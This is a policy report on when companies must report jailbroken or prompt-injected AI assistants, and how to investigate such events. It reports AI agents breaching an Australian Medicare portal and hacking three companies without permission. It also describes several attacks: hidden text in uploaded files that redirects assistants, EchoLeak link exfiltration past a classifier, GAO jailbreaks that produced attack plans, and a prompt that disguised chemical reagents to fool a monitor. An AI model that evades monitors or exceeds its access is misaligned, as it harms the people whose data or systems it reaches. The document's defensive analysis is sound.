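New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to report a "cybersecurity incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The rule defines a "cybersecurity event" more broadly, as any attempt, successful or not, to gain unauthorised access to a system or to disrupt or misuse it, which can include a failed jailbreak. An event becomes a reportable incident only if it is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of the firm's operations, involves ransomware in a material part of the firm's systems, or affects the firm and requires it to notify another government body.

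The last condition can shorten other deadlines. If a manipulated assistant leaks records and the insurer has to notify California's Attorney General, California allows several weeks. But owing that notice to a government body also makes the incident reportable in New York, and the insurer has to notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that it is reportable. The same applies when the incident happened at a vendor that runs the assistant for the insurer. More than 20 other states have adopted versions of a model law for insurers that has a similar definition, and many of them set a deadline of about three days.

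Banks also have to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. The federal rule does not mention authorisation, so it covers accidents and outages as well as attacks. The incident must have materially disrupted or degraded the bank's services or operations, or be reasonably likely to do so. A false refund falls far below that threshold. A bank that had to shut down a manipulated assistant might reach it if most of its customers had no other way to make payments. The rule does not apply to insurers.

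The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a different test to non-bank lenders and other financial businesses. Its Safeguards Rule requires them to report within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers "without the authorization of the individual to which the information pertains". Under this wording, what the company allowed the chatbot's user to do is irrelevant, because only the person described in the data can authorise its release. The rule covers car dealers that arrange loans, so a dealership might have to report if its sales chatbot leaked loan applications, but not if the chatbot only offered a car for a dollar.

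### Health data and state breach laws

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the vendors that handle patient data for them. A breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises its security or privacy. The law presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the company has to weigh how sensitive the data were, who received them, whether that person viewed them and how far it has reduced the risk. If an assistant displayed a stranger's diagnosis in a chat window, the user will usually have viewed it, which counts against the company.

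The company must tell the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must tell the Department of Health and Human Services at the same time. It can report smaller breaches to the department annually.

This rule's definition of a breach does not list alteration, so manipulation that corrupts a medical record without revealing it to anyone may require no notice. HIPAA's separate security rule defines a "security incident" to include attempted or successful unauthorised modification. Companies have to document such incidents and their outcomes, and vendors have to report them to the insurer or hospital they serve. As with the GDPR's internal record, this leaves evidence for a later investigation without warning anyone else.

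All 50 states have their own breach laws, which mostly cover data that a thief could use. California's law covers names combined with details such as social security numbers, medical information, or account numbers with the codes needed to use them. An assistant that revealed only a customer's name and postal address would probably breach the GDPR but not this law. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the Californians affected. If it affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also notify the Attorney General within a further 15 days.

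New York also allows 30 days, but its law covers access as well as acquisition. To decide whether access occurred, a company may consider whether someone viewed, used or altered the information without valid authorisation. Because it mentions alteration, New York's law fits manipulated records better than HIPAA's breach rule does, although the data must still be of a type the law lists.

### The critical infrastructure rule is still pending

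The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 would create the broadest federal duty to report cyber incidents, but it depends on a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has yet to put into force. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

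Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The Act covers events that "actually" jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority", and excludes those that only threatened to. An injected instruction would therefore not qualify if a guardrail stopped it before the agent acted on it. Whether a manipulated chatbot ever qualifies will depend mostly on how large an incident has to be under the final rule. Many commenters on the proposed rule asked for a narrower scope.

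Organisations can already report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from public disclosure. In November 2026 the agency introduced a form on which organisations indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. Mascellino mentions no separate category for manipulated AI systems, so a company would have to describe an injection in terms meant for other attacks. Government contractors may soon have another deadline, because forthcoming rules on sensitive but unclassified federal information would require them to report breaches within 72 hours (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

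### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines a critical safety incident in four parts, and New York and Illinois use almost the same wording. A jailbreak could meet some parts of the definition, but only in extreme cases.

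**Model weights.** Accessing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, changing them or stealing them is an incident under this part only if death or bodily injury results. An ordinary jailbreak does none of these, though an attacker could conceivably use an injection to make an agent inside the developer's network copy the weights.

A catastrophic harm incident is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer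 or user.

This part fits a jailbreak best. A user who got past a model's safeguards, obtained expert help with a nerve agent and killed 60 people would clearly have caused a critical safety incident. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. If the attack killed three people, the answer is less clear. It would be the kind of event the legislature feared, but the defined risk, which requires more than 50 casualties, would not have materialised. The narrower reading, under which this attack is not a critical safety incident, follows the wording more closely, but a developer that relied on it to stay silent about a chemical attack would be taking a considerable risk.

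In a cyberattack, a jailbroken agent may do most of the work while the attacker approves each step. The attacker's approval could then count as the "meaningful human oversight" that takes the attack outside the definition. Legislators presumably meant oversight by someone trying to prevent harm, but the text does not specify this. In the Binance theft, the loss was more than six times the property threshold, and intangible property counts, but the definition's other conditions may not have been met. Published accounts describe people carrying out the theft, and do not establish that the internal AI tool was a frontier model or acted unsupervised.

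A developer must report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Because one injured person is enough, this is the most realistic way for a prompt injection to become reportable. Suppose hidden text in a referral makes a hospital's agent change a dose and a patient falls ill. The hospital has lost control of the agent in the everyday sense, but in AI safety the phrase usually means that a model has escaped human control altogether, and a hijacked agent is still doing what an outsider wants. The laws don't define the phrase, but their definition of catastrophic risk refers to evading the control of a "developer or user", so the broader meaning is at least arguable.

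**Deception of the developer.** This category applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, so it comes closest to the view that near misses should be reported. A user deceiving the model, as in most jailbreaks, is not enough. But some jailbreaks instruct the model to disguise its answer, as when red-teamers had Claude call chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that a classifier would miss them. The model then deceives the developer's monitoring, and the laws do not require it to do so on its own initiative.

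A developer could argue that this was the user's deception, carried out through the model. Whether that is right is unsettled, but it matters only for dangerous content, because an assistant that disguises an unauthorised discount does not increase catastrophic risk. The laws also exclude evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, and therefore most red-teaming. They cover only the developer's monitoring, so getting a model to evade a guardrail installed by a bank or insurer would not count.

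### The laws bind developers, not deployers

A frontier developer is someone who trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An insurer that builds an assistant on such a model has no duty to report under any of the three laws. Training a purchased model further is unlikely to change this. California and New York count later training towards the total, but the total includes only computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, and adapting a model to insurance claims takes a tiny fraction of the threshold.

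The company that first learns of an injury may therefore have no duty to report it, and the developer, which does, may never hear of it. All three states let members of the public submit reports, so a deployer could report that way. The agencies must review developers' reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Deployers will learn little from the reports submitted, because these are exempt from public records laws and the states will publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029.

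The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so delaying a formal decision does not extend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement begins in January 2027, and an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

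Illinois adopted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, and they must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, and duties to publish a safety framework and commission audits follow a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In practice, a developer active in all three states will have to work to the 72-hour limit.

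### The risk of staying silent

A company with no duty to report can still break the law by what it tells the public. All three AI laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how the developers manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could violate this ban by advertising its safeguards against weapons requests as effective while knowing of a jailbreak that reliably defeated them, even if no critical safety incident had occurred.

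Deployers face a similar risk under the general ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. In January 2025 the agency finalised an order against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photos or videos could not trick the system. Later that year the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content. Neither case concerned a jailbreak, but a vendor makes the same kind of claim when it calls its assistant impossible to manipulate or quotes a detection rate that holds only on its own test set.

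Courts have been less consistent about statements to investors. In 2024, a federal judge let the SEC pursue fraud claims against the software company SolarWinds over the description of security practices on its website, but dismissed claims over the filings the company made just after discovering a major breach. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The ruling suggests that companies risk more by overstating their safeguards in advance than by describing an attack incompletely while still investigating it.

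Concealing a breach can lead to a criminal conviction. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, formerly Uber's chief security officer. Hackers had downloaded data on 57 million people in 2016. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements, while Sullivan hid the breach from the FTC, which was already investigating the company's security. The court rejected his lawyers' argument that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access. A company likewise cannot pay someone for a jailbreak that exposed real customers' data and then treat it as authorised research.

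Delaying disclosure can harm a company even when there is no legal penalty. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

### US triggers and deadlines in December 2026

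| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Form 8-K Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident | Listed company | The public, through an SEC filing | 4 business days after judging it material |
| New York financial services rule | Incident that risks material harm to operations, involves ransomware or requires notice to another government body | Firms licensed by DFS | DFS | 72 hours after determination |
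| Federal banking rule | Incident that materially disrupts a bank, or is reasonably likely to | Bank | Its federal regulator | 36 hours after determination |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Unauthorised acquisition of unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers | Non-bank financial business | FTC | 30 days after discovery |
| HIPAA | Breach of protected health information | Health insurer or provider | People affected; the health department | 60 days after discovery; yearly report to the department if fewer than 500 people |
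| California breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of listed personal data | Business that owns or licenses the data | People affected; Attorney General if more than 500 | 30 days after discovery; Attorney General within 15 days of that notice |
| New York breach law | Unauthorised access to listed personal data, or its acquisition | Business that owns or licenses the data | People affected; state authorities | 30 days after discovery |
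| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Qualifying cyber incident | Covered critical infrastructure organisation | CISA | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office within DFS | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief |
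| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| All three AI laws | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developer | Appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering the risk |

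## Whether bypasses that caused no harm should be reported

Suppose hidden text in an uploaded file makes an insurer's AI assistant email another person's claim to an outside address, but the attacker has mistyped the address and the message never leaves the company's mail server. Most of the EU and US rules would probably not require the insurer to report this to any authority, because nobody received the data and no service stopped. But the insurer now knows of an injection that worked, which could matter to every other company using the same model.

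### What each company can see

Companies that use the same model may share a weakness, but each has only its own logs. If hidden text bypasses the safeguards on an insurer's assistant, a bank or hospital using the same model cannot check the insurer's records to learn that the text would also work on its own assistant.

The model's provider may miss the pattern even though it handles traffic from all its customers. It may have the text, but it does not know whose claim it was or that the insurer had forbidden emails to outside addresses. If the insurer runs an open model on its own machines, the provider receives nothing.

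Customers are unlikely to fill this gap. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of people who had problems with consumer products, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people report problems with AI systems the same way, most complaints about manipulated assistants will go to deployers, which usually have no duty to pass them on.

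Opponents of reporting harmless bypasses have a better argument when the weakness is in the insurer's own setup, such as an assistant that can email any address. Before reporting, the insurer could partly check whether this is the case by running the hidden text against the same model with different instructions and tools. If the text still manipulates the model, other deployers are probably exposed.

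### Who decides what an event is called

Companies mostly decide for themselves how to classify an event, and the classification affects how soon outsiders learn of it. A security incident may start a legal deadline for reporting, but a company can publish a research finding whenever it likes. OpenAI classified its agents' use of a German wiki as a research finding, not a security incident, and disclosed it months later.

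The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal also came to light late. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* dates the agent's intrusion to 18 June 2026 and OpenAI's email to the responsible department to 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI had known for about a month by then, so roughly two thirds of the delay came before it noticed the breach. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach would not have shortened that part. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

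In a similar event, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

None of these three events involved manipulation. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed the Australian sites during internal training and evaluation. The Medicare and Gemini events were not pure near misses either, since the agents got into other organisations' systems without permission. The events are still relevant to jailbreaks, because a company that finds a harmless bypass in its own logs has at least as much freedom as in these cases to decide what to call it and whom to tell.

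Under a near-miss rule, the company would still classify each event first, because only it has the logs, and whether an event could have caused harm is easier to dispute than whether it did. Supporters can answer that a rule could require reports based on plainer facts, such as an agent sending data to an address that no task had called for. Outside auditors could then compare the company's reports with its records. Six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Such audits would help here only if they covered events the companies chose not to report.

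### Bypasses that outsiders found

A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is a clear recent example of manipulation without harm. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how its investigators tried to get attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. Two of the chatbots produced plans for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The prompts set off safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were workable.

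These jailbreaks produced manipulated outputs but had no consequences because the users were auditors. A real attacker's conversations might have looked much the same to the companies. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), one company locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had given them the information. That company had a sign that something was wrong, but because nobody was hurt, the state AI laws would normally not have required it to report anything.

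The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material. They also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. The first objection is relevant to how serious the failures were, but the safeguards still failed. GAO tested each platform with a single scenario, so the results cannot show how often such attempts succeed or which platform is safest.

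A public warning can avoid teaching attackers anything. GAO published its findings without revealing its methods or which chatbot had produced which plan. But a deployer that wants to block the technique needs the details GAO withheld, so those have to be shared privately, if at all. Secrecy matters more for new techniques, which are also the most useful to report, than for common ones, which attackers already have.

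In a second case, in June 2026, the British security firm Mindgard found that small changes to harmless-looking prompts could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which relays a BBC report, quotes OpenAI as saying it had investigated and added safeguards against that type of prompt. Telling a provider about a bypass can therefore lead to a specific repair. The article does not give the dates when OpenAI first heard of the flaw or made the change, so it does not show whether a private report would have been enough without press coverage.

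### Fear of what a report might start

Opponents fear that a duty to report near misses would make some companies look less carefully for bypasses, because a record of one could later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

Survey evidence suggests that fear already keeps companies from reporting actual breaches. In a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software, 53% had withheld breach reporting "due to fear of backlash", and 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months. Yet 85% supported mandatory disclosure of breaches.

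If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 38% support compulsory disclosure and have also withheld a report. HiddenLayer calls this hypocrisy. A kinder explanation is that a company that reports alone suffers embarrassment that its silent competitors avoid, and a rule that binds everyone removes this disadvantage. The same reasoning would favour a duty to report near misses, at least if authorities enforced it evenly.

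The survey warrants some caution. HiddenLayer profits from concern about AI breaches, and its press release describes 31% as "over a third". The web page for the full report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), cites research from more than 500 security professionals, not 250. The release does not specify who the respondents should have reported to or whether any law required them to report. Respondents most often cited malware in public model and code repositories as the source of breaches (35%), so the survey cannot show how many of the withheld reports involved a jailbreak.

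Supporters of near-miss reporting can propose legal protection in return for reports. A statute could stop a regulator from fining a company on the basis of its own near-miss report, while leaving injured customers free to prove the same facts from other records. Companies would then have less reason to avoid looking for bypasses. A report could still embarrass them unless it were kept confidential.

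### Whether anyone can act on the reports

An authority that learns of the insurer's misdirected email cannot retrain the model or change the assistant's permissions. It might not know which official should read the report. If it also receives thousands of reports based on detectors' false alarms, it may not read the useful one.

Australia's experience partly supports this objection. PM&C found that the government's incident procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for a novel event such as the Medicare breach. Because officials were unsure how new the event was, they did not consider its wider implications across government early on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra. Earlier notice from OpenAI would have helped, but perhaps less than the length of its silence suggests.

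A single reporting desk could make it easier to find the right recipient. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which accepts reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the responsible agency. A similar desk could send a jailbreak technique to the model's provider and a leaked file to the data protection authority. Staff would still need to understand the reports, and the provider may be unable to fix the problem completely. Developers can often patch an ordinary security flaw, but failures of AI models are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself.

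A scheme that covered only techniques that had been reproduced would reduce the number of reports, and a company could put 200 uses of the same hidden text in one report. But it would favour companies with skilled staff. A small deployer may notice that its assistant did something strange and have nobody who can work out why. It could ask its provider to try to reproduce the technique from the logs, but it would first have to remove customers' data from them.

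### Four ways to organise reporting

The objections apply unevenly to the main reporting designs, because the recipients and the incentives differ.

| Design | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains | Who learns the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential near-miss system | A body with no power to punish the reporter | Confidentiality and some protection from penalties | That body; others receive edited lessons |
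| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | The developer of the flawed product | A repair, then freedom to publish | The developer first, and others after a period for repairs |
| Sharing among companies | Members of a group | Other members' warnings | Members only |
| Mandatory notice | A public authority | Compliance with the law | The authority, and others if it passes the report on |

Aviation has the most admired confidential reporting system, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The space agency NASA runs it, rather than the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA with involving the industry early in the system's design.

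NASA also runs the railway version, but few companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted recipient is therefore not enough by itself. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railways. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, and the harms from a general-purpose model cross many industries. A database of working jailbreaks would also be a target for theft. Full anonymity makes it difficult to ask the reporter for the logs, and nobody may be able to reproduce the event without them.

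Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is better suited to a technique that has been reproduced. The report goes to someone who can change the model, and attackers do not see it while the flaw is being repaired. Publishing an ordinary software flaw after a patch mainly endangers users who have not installed the patch. A provider that hosts its own model can protect every customer at once, but if its new filter blocks only some versions of the attack, publishing the method exposes every customer. The developer of an open model cannot update the copies that companies have already downloaded. The publication date should therefore depend on how well the repair works, with a final deadline so that a developer cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

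Sharing within a group of companies is probably the fastest design. A bank that finds hidden text in a loan application could send it to other banks the same afternoon, and they could search their own files for it. But a group of large banks would not warn a small hospital that uses the same model, and competing members may hold back their most revealing failures. Wei and Heim suggest that a standard report format would make it easier to share reports within an industry. The same format would also help if members later agreed to send their reports to the provider.

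Mandatory notice is the only one of the four that reaches companies that would rather stay silent. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from manufacturers legally required to submit them. Near-miss systems, however, tend to be voluntary. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, and a jailbroken answer could fall under such a rule even if nobody acted on it. But a rule based on content depends on what the state forbids people to say, and it would miss the insurer's email, which contained nothing illegal in itself.

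Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to combine learning with punishment, because the threat of a fine discourages the candid reports that learning requires. This suggests using separate channels for the two. For most near misses, the evidence favours reporting techniques that have been reproduced privately to the provider, and requiring the provider to warn other customers whose systems those techniques could affect. Requiring every deployer to report every harmless bypass to an authority has much weaker support, because detection is too uneven and no existing system provides evidence that such reports would lead to repairs.

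### Reforms proposed in late 2026

The most relevant new proposal comes from an Australian review, which recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Misaligned behaviour means that a model pursues something its developer did not intend, which can happen without hurting anyone. Such a rule could therefore cover near misses that fall below the thresholds in US state law. Whether it would cover jailbreaks is less clear, because a jailbroken model may only be following the wrong person's instructions, but the recommendation's list is explicitly not exhaustive.

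On 10 November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced planned legislation that would require frontier developers to report incidents to officials and submit their models to outside evaluation, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the proposal as covering companies that develop and operate frontier models. An insurer that builds an assistant on someone else's model would probably not be covered, so the new regulator might never hear about the misdirected email.

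The regulator could also impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government is also considering changes to criminal law, including an offence of "failure to prevent". Strong penalties may make developers more careful and less willing to conceal serious breaches. They could also discourage developers from voluntarily reporting near misses, unless the legislation protects such reports or has another body receive them.

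US Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO test, wants to require AI companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. Such reports could help the police stop a user who is planning an attack, but the requirement would not cover a jailbreak by a curious user who has committed no crime. Other companies also would not learn from a police report how a user got past the safeguards.

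## From alert to report: investigating and escalating four events

No law yet requires companies to report harmless bypasses in general, so a company that finds a manipulated output must apply existing rules to whatever evidence it has kept. The first sign may be a detector's alert, a customer's complaint, a journalist's question or a warning from the model's provider. Staff must then work out what happened, sometimes while a deadline is already running.

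### The records an investigator needs

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. The table lists other records that help show whether manipulation caused an output.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, with the operator's instructions then in force | Whether someone attempted a manipulation, and which rule the answer broke |
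| Uploaded and retrieved documents, both as files and as the text the model received | Whether a document contained hidden instructions |
| Raw outputs, including links and formatting | What left the conversation |
| Tool requests and responses | Which files the system opened and what it changed |
| User identity and permissions at the time | Whether the recipient was entitled to the data |
| Versions and settings of the model and guardrails | Whether a later test uses the same system |
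| Guardrail scores and the times of alerts | What the company could have known, and when |

Converting an uploaded file to text can remove evidence, so the company needs the original too. A claims handler cannot see white text on a white page, but the model processes it like any other text. The original file shows that somebody hid the text, and the converted version shows that the model received it.

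Raw outputs are necessary because a leak may not appear in the visible answer. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could get an email past the injection classifier by wording it as if it were addressed to a person. The email contained links designed to carry confidential data out of the assistant's context in the web address. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and no customers were compromised. A company that logged only the visible answer could have missed such an attack.

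OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the model version along with the output because it makes faults easier to trace. For agents, Meghnagi and colleagues recommend giving every step of a task a shared identifier, so that an investigator can connect a document retrieved by one agent to a payment requested by another. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that it can be hard to prove what data a system accessed without records of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources.

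### What the logs cost in privacy

Customers tell an insurer's assistant about illnesses, accidents and debts. A complete log of these conversations is itself a target, and its theft would be a much larger breach than event B. *AI in Business Operations* points out that chat histories can be especially revealing because they combine questions, internal documents and patterns of response. It also lists unlawful storage in logs as an incident companies should plan for.

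Meghnagi and colleagues would treat the logs as archives of sensitive data, with strict access controls, limited retention and masking where feasible. But these protections can remove the evidence an investigator needs. If the insurer deletes conversations after 30 days, the relevant ones may be gone when somebody notices event D months later. If it masks every customer number, it can no longer show that the claim in event B belonged to someone else.

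A reasonable compromise is to replace each customer number with a code and store the key separately. The insurer could keep the full text for a short period and the codes, tool requests and version numbers for longer. It could also suspend deletion for any conversation under investigation. After a conversation was deleted, the coded records would still show that a customer had received someone else's file. The insurer probably keeps application papers for other reasons, which would help with event D.

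### Why the same prompt may not work twice

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a leak in one session and a refusal in the next. By the time of the test, the provider may also have updated the model, the vendor may have updated a filter, or somebody may have removed a file from the document store.

Running the prompt again is still useful, provided the investigator does it often enough. If a technique works with probability p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent runs is:

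(1 − p)ⁿ

A technique that works one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. An investigator would need 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

When comparing runs with and without the suspect text, the investigator should add a third run that replaces the text with harmless words of similar length, because any change to a prompt can alter the answer. The tests should use invented customers and disconnected tools so that a successful test can't leak another real claim or send another payment.

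Suppose the assistant reveals a stranger's claim in 12 of 50 runs with the hidden text and in none of 50 without it. If the text made no difference, the chance of all 12 leaks falling in the first group would be less than 1 in 8,000, so this result is strong evidence that the text caused the leak.

Event D is harder to test because the output is a number. If repeated scores for the same application usually varied by about three points, a jump from 48 to 62 would be obvious. But the insurer would need to run each version roughly 70 times for a one-point difference to reach twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a difference varies by chance.

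Manipulation may have caused an output even if an investigator cannot reproduce it. A company doesn't need to finish these tests before reporting a leak under the GDPR, because leaks caused by ordinary error count too. The tests matter more for finding the right repair, warning the provider and establishing the causal link that the AI Act requires.

Investigators may want another language model to help them search the logs. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a leading model's safeguards may make it refuse to analyse attack prompts. They suggest arranging access in advance to an alternative, such as an open model in an isolated environment. Any model used this way will process text written to manipulate models, so it should have no tools or access to customer records.

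### Searching for other uses of the technique

An investigator who has found one manipulated output should assume there may be others. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises looking for signs of an attack on other potential targets as well as the known ones. A superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere unnoticed.

OWASP suggests running new detection rules over old logs and storing a fingerprint, or hash, of each malicious prompt. An ordinary hash finds exact copies quickly, but changing one character of the prompt changes the hash. So the company also needs to search for text with a similar meaning, which will return some innocent messages.

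For many enterprise systems, searching for an attack's effects should work better than searching for its wording. In event B, the insurer can list every session in which the assistant opened a file belonging to someone other than the logged-in customer. In event C, it can list payout changes made through the assistant and ask the customers to confirm them. In event D, it can compare the text extracted from each application with the text visible on the page, then rescore the applications that contain hidden words.

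### The order of decisions

The insurer's staff can follow this order, though the steps will overlap when a deadline is short:

1. Contain the event. Remove the permission or connection that the manipulation used, and stop the whole service only if that is not enough.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, files, instructions and settings before anybody changes them.
3. Establish the consequence. Find out who received which data, what the system changed, whether money moved and who relied on the output.
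4. Identify the laws that may apply. The answer depends on the data, where the people affected live, and the company's industry and role.
5. Fix the time of awareness. Write down what staff knew at each point and how they knew it.
6. Notify, starting with the shortest deadline, and state what is still unknown.
7. Follow up. Search for other uses of the technique, repair the weakness, test the repair and send any later reports.

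The first two steps can conflict because rewriting the operator's instructions can destroy evidence. Disconnecting a tool stops the damage and leaves the model and its instructions unchanged. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to cut an agent's access to a single connection within minutes. For the most severe incidents, OWASP gives the example of starting containment in under 15 minutes.

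NIST notes that some organisations redirect an attacker to an isolated system to gather more evidence. It warns that the delay can be dangerous and says the response team should first discuss the plan with the legal department. In event C, watching the attacker on the live system could let another customer's payout go to the wrong account.

Companies also need to assess severity separately from the legal duty to report. OWASP's guide scores an incident from 1 to 4 on several types of impact, such as data, availability and reputation, and uses the highest score as the overall severity. A widely shared screenshot could give event A a higher score than a leak of one claim, even though only the leak may require a report. The score helps a company decide how many people to assign, but not whether to notify an authority.

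OWASP's broad definition of an AI incident includes unintended outcomes, but its guide also tells companies to teach employees that not every successful prompt injection needs to be reported or escalated. That is sensible as long as someone first checks what the injection did. An employee may dismiss a strange answer as harmless without knowing that the assistant opened another customer's file while producing it.

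Someone also has to be in charge. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, an AI incident has at least four natural owners: the security team, the AI platform team, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. NIST suggests appointing one person to lead each incident. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) advises using the same monitoring and logs for several reporting regimes and applying terms such as "serious" consistently across them. The insurer could then record the facts once and send each authority the parts it requires.

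After the repair, Meghnagi and colleagues would rerun a fixed set of attacks and ordinary tasks. A new instruction that stops the assistant from revealing claims might also stop customers from seeing their own.

### When an alert becomes awareness

NIST advises organisations to declare an incident when an event meets criteria set in advance, taking known false positives into account. A company can choose those criteria, but applying them slowly does not delay the point at which it counts as aware of a breach under the GDPR.

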